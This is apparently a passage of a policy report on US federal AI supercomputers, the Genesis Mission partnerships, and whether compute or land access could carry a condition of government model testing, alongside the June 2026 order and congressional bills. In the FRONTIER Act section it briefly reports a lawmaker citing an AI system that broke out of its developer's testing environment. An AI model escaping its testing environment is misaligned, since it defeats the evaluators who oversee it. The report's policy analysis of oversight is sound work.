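The Genesis Mission covers research in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. Trump's November 2025 order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), directs the Secretary of Energy to build a platform that joins the laboratories' supercomputers with cloud services, scientific datasets and AI models. The platform must be able to support large-scale model training.

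Section 5(c) deals with outside partners. The secretary must write standard partnership agreements, including ones for using data and sharing models. He must also set policies on who owns, licenses and sells the results, including discoveries from AI-directed experiments. He must hold outside collaborators to "uniform and stringent" rules on data access and cybersecurity, and to classification, privacy and export-control law. He must also set up procedures for vetting anyone who wants to use the program's resources. Trump gave deadlines for many other tasks in the order but none for these four.

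These are security and commercial conditions. The model-sharing agreement comes closest to a testing condition, because a laboratory that receives a copy of a company's model could test it, but Trump did not ask for such tests. Section 6, "Evaluation and Reporting", requires annual reports on the program's progress, including the scope and results of its partnerships, but does not mention evaluating models for dangerous abilities.

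Much depends on how the department sets the details. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, notes that the order does not refer to any new or existing regulations. The law firm Carlton Fields, in *Launching the Genesis Mission*, told companies to expect detailed negotiations over data, model sharing, liability, intellectual property and cybersecurity, but did not list government evaluation. However, the order directs the secretary to structure partnerships to "maximize public benefit", and he could probably use that provision to add a testing term to the standard agreements without a new presidential order.

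### The machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne

The Department of Energy announced its main computing partnerships in October 2025, a month before the Genesis order. It planned two machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with the chip designer AMD and the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The first, Lux, uses a new model in which the department and private partners both invest and share the computing power. The second, Discovery, is an ordinary government purchase due in 2028. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) puts the public and private investment at more than $1 billion but does not divide it between the machines or the partners. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*, citing Reuters, reported that the companies would pay for the hardware and software,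 which is hard to reconcile with the department's account of joint investment.

Lux has more than 4,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train AI models. The department expected to deploy it in early 2026, and it opened to scientific users in November, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Its first Genesis projects include designing fusion plants, building AI models for new materials, and forecasting river levels for power stations in the Tennessee Valley.

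Half of Lux's computing time goes to the Genesis Mission. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, AMD will use some of the other half for its own development and testing and offer some to paying public or private partners. A customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run about 40 nodes (servers with eight GPUs each) continuously. Paid projects can last up to five years.

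The plans for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois are larger but at a much earlier stage. In October 2025 the department announced a partnership with the chip designer Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle to build two machines, Equinox with 10,000 GPUs and Solstice with 100,000. Oracle would also give researchers immediate access to its cloud computing. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) gives no price and does not explain how the government and the companies would divide the computing time. The department expected delivery of Equinox in 2026, but in July 2026 the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* described both machines as "still in early stages of development".

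In the same month, nine months after the announcement, Argonne asked companies and universities how to build and pay for a national supercomputing center with about 100,000 GPUs, the size planned for Solstice. Nvidia had agreed to supply chips, but the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months, according to *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026). Organizations could help fund the center or reserve capacity in it. Argonne has switched on a smaller system, TARA, with 2,688 Nvidia chips, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber.

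| Machine | Size | Money | Who gets computing time | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 GPUs | Part of more than $1 billion, shared with Discovery | Half for Genesis, half for AMD and paying partners | Open to scientific users |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | To be far faster than Frontier, the laboratory's current flagship | Part of the same sum | Scientific researchers; no private share announced | Due in 2028 |
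| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 GPUs | No figure announced | Researchers; companies' share not announced | No delivery known |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 GPUs | No figure announced | Researchers; companies' share not announced | No delivery known |

### Agreements with AI developers

On December 18, 2025, the Department of Energy announced that 24 organizations had signed memoranda of understanding to collaborate on the Genesis Mission. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them, along with suppliers such as AMD, Nvidia and Oracle. Each either had answered a public request from the department or already had a related project with it. Signing therefore shows interest in working together but does not mean that a company has received computing time.

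The resources announced since then have mostly come from the companies. In July 2026 the department reported more than $800 million in commitments from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, which it had set up to organize the partnerships. The members offered computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding (Department of Energy, 2026). By November industry's commitments had reached $2.5 billion, and the consortium had about 70 members (FedScoop, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

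The government needs companies' computing credits. Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, told FedScoop that the program was "limited by funding". Both chambers of Congress had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a draft Senate bill would provide about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Officials who depend on a company's credits are in a weak position to demand that it submit its models for testing.

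The Department of Energy's laboratories hold scientific data that companies cannot easily buy elsewhere. It comes from decades of federally funded experiments, and much of it is unpublished or hard to use. In November 2025 the department asked for advice on a public-private consortium to prepare this data for AI models, citing section 50404 of Public Law 119-21, passed that year (Department of Energy, 2025). This part of the program therefore has a basis in statute as well as in Trump's order, and a future president could not remove the statutory basis by revoking the order.

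### Missing terms and unpublished terms

Only the Genesis order is available as a complete legal text. The public evidence on the partnerships themselves is mainly announcements and a web page for Lux customers. These would not necessarily mention every contract term, so if they omit a safety testing condition, that is much weaker evidence that none exists than an omission from the order would be.

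| Arrangement | Public evidence | Model evaluation | Where a term could still be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission order | Full text | No requirement | The standard agreements written under it |
| Lux | Announcement and customer page | Not mentioned | The contract with AMD; user agreements and laboratory policies |
| Discovery | Announcement | Not mentioned | The purchase contract; later user agreements |
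| Equinox and Solstice | Announcements | Not mentioned | Contracts with Nvidia and Oracle; later user agreements |
| Memoranda with 24 organizations | Announcement and list of signatories | Not mentioned | The memoranda and any project agreements that follow |

User agreements matter more than supplier contracts because Nvidia and AMD provide the chips but another company may train a model on them. Leased sites have the same problem, since an AI developer may rent space from the site's operator. A laboratory can solve it more easily than a landlord can because the laboratory deals with each user directly.

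The memoranda are also worth reading closely because they could contain a promise to cooperate with evaluations, like the one Biden's testing clause called for. If they do, the department has already done part of what Biden wanted without using a lease. Its announcement describes them only as agreements to collaborate on science.

### Where the department tests models

The department helps test models for nuclear risk, a task Biden gave it in his October 2024 memorandum. Its nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, has the specialists to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon.

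Anthropic announced in August 2025 that NNSA had been assessing its models for nuclear proliferation risks since April 2024. The company, NNSA and the national laboratories had also built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It is meant to flag someone asking how to enrich uranium for a bomb, but not a chemistry student asking how reactors work.

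Anthropic's work with NNSA began more than a year and a half before the Genesis Mission, and no known term tied it to computing time. Anthropic cooperated because it could not properly check its models for nuclear risk without experts cleared to see classified material, most of whom work for the government. The need for that expertise gave Anthropic a reason to have its models tested, as a testing condition on compute was supposed to do, but a company that did not want to know the risk could decline to take part.

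NNSA is also acquiring two new supercomputers, one planned for 2027 and the other for 2028, mainly to speed up the work of its own scientists and engineers (Bennet, 2026, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*). These machines give NNSA little to offer an outside developer in exchange for testing.

The Genesis Mission has a separate program for evaluating scientific models. Its Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) is developing "rigorous evaluation and safety tools" to make scientific AI reliable and its results reproducible, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility. The Department of Energy says the larger Genesis consortium also has a working group on "AI Model Development and Validation". Validation usually means checking whether a model gives correct results. A model that predicts very accurately how toxins behave would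 do well on such a check, but that accuracy might worry an evaluator looking for weapons risks.

ModCon's tools could still be useful for safety testing. Laboratory staff who can run a biology model and measure its abilities have much of what they need to test it for misuse. They would also need a mandate to look for dangerous abilities, access to the finished model, and someone to receive the results.

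### A model trained partly on Lux

Suppose Birch, an American startup, is building a model to design proteins for new medicines. It buys the minimum amount of time on Lux for six months, starts training the model there, and finishes on chips rented from a private cloud company.

The minimum purchase buys a substantial amount of training. Each Lux GPU can perform 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision often used for AI. At that peak speed, 175,000 node-hours would yield:

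175,000 × 8 GPUs × 3,600 seconds × 5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

Real training runs achieve only part of the peak. At 40 percent of peak, Birch would get about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the general reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 AI order. But if Birch trains mainly on biological sequence data, that total would be about 100 times the order's lower threshold of 10²³ for such models, and the training would have had to be reported to the Commerce Department while the order was in force.

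Birch must apply to the laboratory before it can buy time. The Genesis order also calls for strict vetting of anyone seeking access to the program's resources. It is slightly unclear whether those procedures cover the half of Lux that the laboratory does not dedicate to Genesis, but the order's wording is broad and the laboratory would probably vet all users anyway. Vetting could identify a foreign owner or a security risk among Birch's staff, but it would not reveal what the model can do once trained.

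If Birch uses only its own protein data, the main rules concern what it may put on Lux. The system can handle data under ordinary export controls, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory had not yet added support for health records or for data under the stricter rules for military technology. If Birch also uses federal datasets, it would need to follow the department's data-access rules and probably sign a data-use agreement. That agreement could limit what Birch does with a model trained on the data, so it would be a natural place to require testing.

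Lux has what the department calls Moderate security controls, the same level as Frontier. These protect the system and the work on it, including Birch's model while it is on Lux. The laboratory can watch for misuse and suspend an account, but it does not have to know whether a protein model could help someone design a toxin.

No known published term gives the government a right to evaluate the finished model. Birch can copy the weights to its private cloud, finish the training and release the model, subject to general laws such as export controls. The private cloud company would have no duty to tell Oak Ridge or CAISI about this.

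The result might differ if Birch had received Genesis research funding instead of paying for its time. Funded teams typically own their inventions, while the government gets rights to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. A right to use a model could help an evaluator obtain a copy, but that right might not cover the weights or a version without safeguards, and it might not apply before release.

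A testing condition for Lux would also have to define what counts as training a model there. If it covered only models trained entirely on Lux, Birch would avoid the condition by doing the last stage of training elsewhere. Wording as broad as Biden's clause (v) would cover Birch's model, even though most companies would see the later version as a new product. The laboratory could limit the burden by exempting small models and models with no plausible misuse, such as one that forecasts river levels.

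Timing is a harder problem because the laboratory's best sanction is to cut off a user's computing time, and Birch may have used all of its time months before the model is ready for a pre-release test. The duty would therefore have to continue after the account closes. The agreement could set a financial penalty for refusing the test or bar the company from federal machines for several years. It could also require one evaluation on Lux before Birch removes the weights and another before release.

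### Would a condition add anything?

The five developers with CAISI agreements, counting Google DeepMind as part of Google, are all on the department's list of 24 signatories. A second testing requirement in their Genesis agreements might add little except paperwork, because CAISI can already test their models wherever they train them, while a condition on Lux would cover only models that used Lux. The companies are also giving the program money and computing power, and might give less if the department attached conditions. Much of the work on the new machines, such as forecasting river temperatures, poses little risk of the kind CAISI looks for.

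This argument is weaker for other companies. Amazon Web Services, IBM and Nvidia signed Genesis memoranda, and they or their parent companies build AI models, but none is among the five. Meta was not on the December list. Smaller companies like Birch may be the most important group, because a specialized biology model can be dangerous with far less computing power than a general chatbot needs. CAISI has no known agreement with any such company.

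Supporters of stronger safeguards could counter that the department is giving up its best bargaining position. It controls scarce machines and unusual data, and could set terms before giving a company access. Once the company has its trained model, the government can only request safety testing. Even the five developers with agreements could withdraw from them, and making computing time conditional on testing would give them a reason to stay.

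The strength of that position depends on what the company wants. Lux is too small to give the department much leverage over a leading developer. At the same 40 percent efficiency, a company using all the time not dedicated to Genesis would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations, and AMD needs some of that time itself. OpenAI or Google can use far larger private data centers. The offer is more attractive to a startup because, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, no other system provides GPUs on this scale without a long-term reserved commitment. Federal scientific data may give the department more influence than its chips do, even over the largest companies, because they cannot simply build a substitute.

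The proposed center at Argonne would have about 25 times as many chips as Lux. Private investors would have to provide at least $6 billion for the first phase and would want to know what restrictions apply to the capacity they help pay for. Argonne was still asking about partnership and governance models in August 2026. Officials could include a testing condition in the terms they offer investors, who could then take its cost into account. Adding the condition after investors have signed may require renegotiating contracts worth billions of dollars.

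## June to December 2026: testing returns to the White House agenda and to Congress

On June 2, 2026, eight weeks before the Department of Energy chose a developer for Paducah, Trump signed an order inviting AI developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release. The order puts security agencies in charge of assessing the models. It does not mention federal land or computing time, and no bill before Congress in 2026 is known to make access to either depend on testing.

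### Why the White House changed course

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyberattack abilities, and withheld it from the public because of the danger. The Substack post *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) traces the June order to that announcement. The Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times supports this account, reporting that models like Mythos had thrown the administration's "hands-off AI strategy into disarray".

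Cyberattacks also gave officials a practical reason to want early access to models. An attacker can use a model like Mythos to find unknown flaws in software, but a defender who gets the model first can find and repair the same flaws. Much of the June order is about this kind of defense. For example, Trump told officials to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools to protect themselves.

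The law firm K&L Gates wrote in the National Law Review that the order was the administration's first direct response to the national-security implications of advanced models. It was Trump's first order on the subject, but Lutnick had told CAISI to evaluate such risks a year earlier.

The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for May 21 over concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The May draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days. Trump settled on 30. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, had warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new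 models.

The administration also used compulsory powers that month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos technology. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it lifted the controls on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, around the start of July. Developers deciding whether to join the voluntary testing program would have known that the government could restrict a model by other means. That may have encouraged them to cooperate, although the order sets no penalty for staying out.

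### The June 2026 AI order, step by step

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to design the testing process. The Treasury leads it together with the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

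The agencies must first develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure a model's advanced cyber abilities. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and CISA. Officials can share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn its model's result without seeing the tests.

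The "covered frontier model" label in Trump's order depends only on cyber ability, whereas the tests in Biden's October 2024 memorandum covered a wider range of risks. Trump's order would not cover a biology model that could help someone design a toxin but was poor at hacking, even if its developer had trained it on a federal supercomputer. CAISI could still test such a model under a voluntary agreement.

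The agencies must then work with developers on a voluntary framework. A company can use it to ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition. The company can also give the government access to a covered model, with protections for its confidential information and intellectual property, and help officials select "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

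The government may have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to these other partners, who may get it before the public does. If a company plans to give a model to several banks on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1, the government could have it from August 2, about two months before public release. Offering access on August 30 would also meet the order's terms, because 30 days is a maximum. The order does not specify how to count the days if a company skips the partners and releases directly to the public.

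Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite Section 3 as their authority for a licensing system, but the clause does not repeal their powers under other laws, and Section 5 preserves them. K&L Gates describes the clause as an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing, which is broader than its wording.

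A testing condition in a lease would therefore probably be compatible with the order. The Department of Energy would rely on its power to lease land, and a tenant could agree to an evaluation without needing the government's approval to release the model. A lease that banned release until the evaluators were satisfied would be much closer to preclearance. Even if the lease required only an evaluation, a company's lawyers would probably cite Section 3(c) as evidence that the president wanted testing to remain voluntary.

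Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA help set the standard and then decide which models meet it. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order gives none. An extra assessor would add time and cost, but would also give the government a second set of experts if a future president reduced the NSA's role.

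### No link to land or compute

The June order treats models the same way regardless of where developers trained them. Like CAISI's agreements, the voluntary framework can therefore cover models that Biden's testing clause would not have applied to. However, a developer can refuse to take part without losing federal land or computing time.

The order offers some benefits to organizations that work with the government. Trusted partners can receive powerful models early, and the White House budget office was to look for grant money for companies developing AI tools that detect software flaws. Recipients don't have to submit a model of their own to get either benefit. A developer would have some reason to join if it wanted to influence who received its model early, though it could also choose its own partners without the government.

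Federal purchasing might create more pressure. TechTarget suggests that taking part may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. A large developer could value those contracts more than space at a federal data center. But a new administration could easily drop an unwritten requirement, and a company cannot be sure how to meet it.

### The contest over who tests

The June order does not name CAISI, which had announced agreements with three more developers in May. Commerce is only consulted, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. According to BGR, the May draft had left the Secretary of Commerce out of the consultations, so someone evidently argued successfully for a Commerce role before June.

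Within about a week of the signing, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security more weight in model evaluation. According to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times, some of their colleagues were upset because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

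A national-security memorandum that the White House published at about the same time also left out CAISI. According to the same account, its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the center. The omission may have been deliberate, given what Cairncross was telling CAISI that month, or it may only reflect the section's focus on agencies that respond to threats.

It is not publicly known whether this memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum 25, in which Biden made AISI the main government contact for developers on testing. If it did, CAISI lost the clearest presidential statement of its role. If Biden's memorandum is still in force, officials have two documents that assign responsibility for AI risks differently. Either way, the practical effect may be small, because CAISI now works from Lutnick's mission statement and the AI Action Plan. A president can also change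 a memorandum as easily as an executive order.

Both sides had reasonable arguments. The NSA has cyberattack specialists and secure systems for secret tests, so it is well placed to judge whether a model could break into a military network. CAISI already had working relationships with five developers and could test for biological and chemical risks too. As a civilian office, it could share its findings with outside researchers, which intelligence agencies are less likely to do.

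The largest developers did not want CAISI to lose its role. In June OpenAI published a policy blueprint that called for more resources and responsibilities for CAISI. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the office was capable of sophisticated testing. Companies may have preferred evaluators they knew to security officials who might consider a model too risky to release. AI analysts told the Wall Street Journal that security officials' concerns about risk could affect companies' release plans under the new order.

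NIST also continued its evaluation work outside CAISI. In July it opened the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). The platform measures performance, so it does not replace CAISI's national-security testing.

### The unpublished framework

The White House met its August 1 deadline for the framework, an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On August 4, officials held staff-level meetings to brief the industry. They did not plan to publish the document and would give details only to participating companies, according to Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

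Officials had shared a draft with industry and received marked-up copies back. When they presented the final version, they did not let attendees scan or photograph it, so even the companies invited to the meetings were relying largely on memory, Axios reported in September. Its sources said it was still unclear what counted as a covered model, and one described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". They said it was also unclear how a company should approach the government and who would review the models.

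The order classifies only the cyber benchmark. Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable, because if officials published it, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and attackers might learn which abilities worried the government. The order neither requires nor forbids publication of the voluntary framework, and the White House could have released the framework's rules on confidentiality, deadlines and access without revealing the tests.

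Secrecy puts smaller developers at a particular disadvantage. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' concern that the government could be deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. A startup absent from the meetings would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* raises the same problem and says the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, the new process might resemble CAISI's existing agreements in practice, with different officials in charge.

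CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and no later release is known. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it contains commitments beyond the order's text, how many developers have joined, or whether a company must give notice before leaving. These details would considerably affect how long the arrangement could last under a president who did not value it.

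### The center in late 2026

An Associated Press report carried by ABC News on November 8 gives the latest detailed account of the testing center, by then under its third name. The center was still part of the Commerce Department, but some staff had left. It had lacked a permanent leader since Chris Fall resigned, so the head of NIST was also its acting director.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought a closer connection to Trump could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. No formal transfer is known, so the center appears to have still been a Commerce office at the start of December, under informal White House supervision.

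The center still publishes general guidance, and the National Law Review notes that it helped write the October practices for AI incidents. But its reports giving results for particular models have stopped, and Congress began asking why in August.

Testing may well have continued, since the center was still evaluating models internally in June and nothing indicates that the five companies withdrew from their agreements. But the amount of testing the center still does is hard to verify without published results, a count of recent tests or the text of the agreements.

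### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord, which he presented as "tremendous self-policing". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor hired by a company could provide useful scrutiny, but such an audit is different from government evaluation of the company's models. Meta and Nvidia signed even though neither has a known testing agreement with the center.

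The administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies' compliance, according to ABC News. No known term lets the government withhold land or computing time from a company that breaks its promises.

Five days later Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge, according to 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian summary of the Associated Press report. The force has 120 days to report, which means early February 2027 if the period began on October 4. It has no known duty to test models, but the choice of leaders suggests that security officials will keep their influence over testing policy.

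### Bills to put testing into law

The House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, is the bill closest to the center's existing work. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST and appoint its director. This center would make voluntary agreements with developers and test for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in both classified and unclassified settings.

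The bill would have helped the center in its contest with the security agencies. The center's director would have to be included in any interagency White House process on AI policy, and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The center would also have 180 days to publish its own definition of a "covered frontier system", which companies could read in advance, unlike the NSA's classified threshold.

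The bill would not have prevented most of the center's other difficulties in 2026. It lets the director publish evaluations but does not require it, so officials could still press the director not to publish. It does not restrict who can dismiss a director or why. It also rules out any regulatory or enforcement power, and the section would expire five years after enactment.

A confidentiality rule in the bill could complicate a testing condition in a lease. Under the rule, if a developer gave the center information, no government could use it to "regulate an activity" of that company related to the information. If a test showed that a tenant had broken a safety term in its lease, the tenant might claim that the Department of Energy was using the result to regulate it, and the department could reply that it was enforcing a contract. Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence that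 exempts leases and computing agreements.

Funding was the main open question in committee. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, twice the $10 million maximum that Congress appropriated for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year, and a future majority could keep the center in law while giving it too little to test anything.

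At the same meeting, the committee voted 29 to 0 to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This pilot program gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. Roll Call describes no proposal to connect it to the testing center that members approved the same day. Most of the program's users probably train models too small to interest the center, so a testing condition would be worthwhile only for large projects or ones with obvious risks, such as work on pathogens.

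Obernolte was also working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a much broader bill. Their Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft in June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill would combine the testing center and the research computing program with rules for large developers, and would override many state AI laws. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

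Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23. That week, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited an advanced AI system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was then in two House committees.

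The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require reviews by private organizations rather than tests run by government evaluators. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they followed it. Organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether safeguards were adequate at the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

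The bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same general threshold as Biden's 2023 AI order. It applies wherever developers obtain their compute, so a company could not avoid its duties by moving from a federal site to a private one. Companies could avoid Biden's testing clause that way, which was its largest gap. The bill would still impose no duties on a startup that trained a risky biology model with 10²⁵ operations, and the Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it.

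In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory government testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a program at the Department of Energy, and developers above a set compute threshold would have to submit models to it before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would put the evaluators in the same department that leases sites and runs the national laboratories' supercomputers. The department could then write a testing term into a lease without relying on Commerce for staff. The bill would already require testing for models above its threshold, but the department could use a lease term to cover smaller ones.

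An earlier Senate proposal, the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024, would have given AISI a basis in law and kept testing voluntary. It passed the Senate Commerce Committee but never became law, and the status of any successor in late 2026 is unclear.

The 2027 defense bill has a better chance of passing than most of these measures because Congress enacts one almost every year. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In late November, lawmakers still had to agree on a final text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identifies total defense spending and possible new military action against Iran as the main disputes. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill together with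 defense spending (Defense Daily, *Kaine*).

It is unclear whether either version of the defense bill includes a provision on testing AI models. The best-documented AI proposals for the final text would restrict chip exports. One would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and giving Chinese users remote access to them, according to Lau and colleagues. These proposals are security conditions on compute because they would control who may use it without requiring model evaluation.

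The Pentagon has separately asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If Congress provides the money and the Pentagon lets outside developers use the machines, the Pentagon could put a testing condition in their user agreements, though no such condition is known.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Is testing voluntary? | Tie to compute |
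|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Approved by House Science in June; no floor vote known | Yes | None |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft; one part introduced as the FRONTIER Act | Voluntary agreements with the center; some duties for large developers | Would make the research computing program permanent; no testing condition known |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; sponsors considering changes | No, but private organizations do the reviews | Compute threshold determines which developers it covers |
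| Future of AI Innovation Act | 2024 version lapsed; status of any successor unclear | Yes | No testing condition known |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed in 2025; later progress unclear | No | Compute threshold determines which developers it covers |
| 2027 defense bill | Final text under negotiation | Unclear whether it covers testing | Chip export limits proposed; no testing condition known |

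### What the election changes

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on November 3, 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and take over in January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced, including the center's bill that the Science Committee approved unanimously.

In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm expects the new majorities to push for safety rules on frontier models, but it considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Trump remains president.

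The Democrats will need Republican support for most laws because, even if they all vote together, they will be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, so a mandatory testing law would be difficult to pass if Trump opposes it. A bill like the AI Security and Innovation Act is more likely to pass because it keeps testing voluntary and has already won support from both parties.

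The new majority may also make bipartisan agreement harder. Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her version would override only less strict state laws, and would add audit and disclosure duties for companies that use AI to build new AI models. These changes could attract Democrats who disliked overriding state laws, but lose Republican votes that the bill needs in the Senate.

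Democrats can influence testing sooner through spending and oversight. They will write the bills that fund the center, and Trump would be unlikely to veto a large spending package over an extra $10 million or $20 million for it. Committee leaders will also be able to subpoena the unpublished framework and the center's agreements with developers, which could show whether either contains terms that officials have not disclosed. The classified benchmark would be harder to obtain, although members with the right access might review it in private.

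Lawmakers are already willing to attach conditions to support for data centers. A July bill by Senator Mark Warner would make some tax benefits depend on meeting efficiency and sustainability standards. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance another bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from data centers' costs. Crowell & Moring mentions no model testing requirement in either bill.

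## Whether a signed lease would have kept the testing clause

Nobody signed a lease containing Biden's testing clause, so there is no direct evidence of how well a contract would have protected it. A close comparison is the subsidy agreement that the Commerce Department signed with the chipmaker Intel in November 2024, which carried a long list of conditions. Nine months later, under Trump, the department released Intel from most of them.

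### A lease signed in December 2024

Suppose Biden had started his leasing program a year earlier. Alder, the hypothetical data center company, signs a 25-year lease with the Department of Energy in December 2024. The lease includes clause (v), and Alder has also signed with the Commerce Department the memorandum on evaluations. Trump takes office a month later and revokes the infrastructure order in July 2025.

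The revocation would not have changed the lease, because by then Alder's duty came from the lease rather than Biden's order. But the officials would have lost their main reason to care about the clause, and a lease manager who overlooked it after July 2025 would not have been disobeying anyone.

| What happens next | Whose agreement it takes | The clause | The testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy insists on testing | Energy's, though Commerce must supply the testers | In force | Continues |
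| Energy ignores the clause | Nobody's | In force but unused | Depends on Commerce and Alder |
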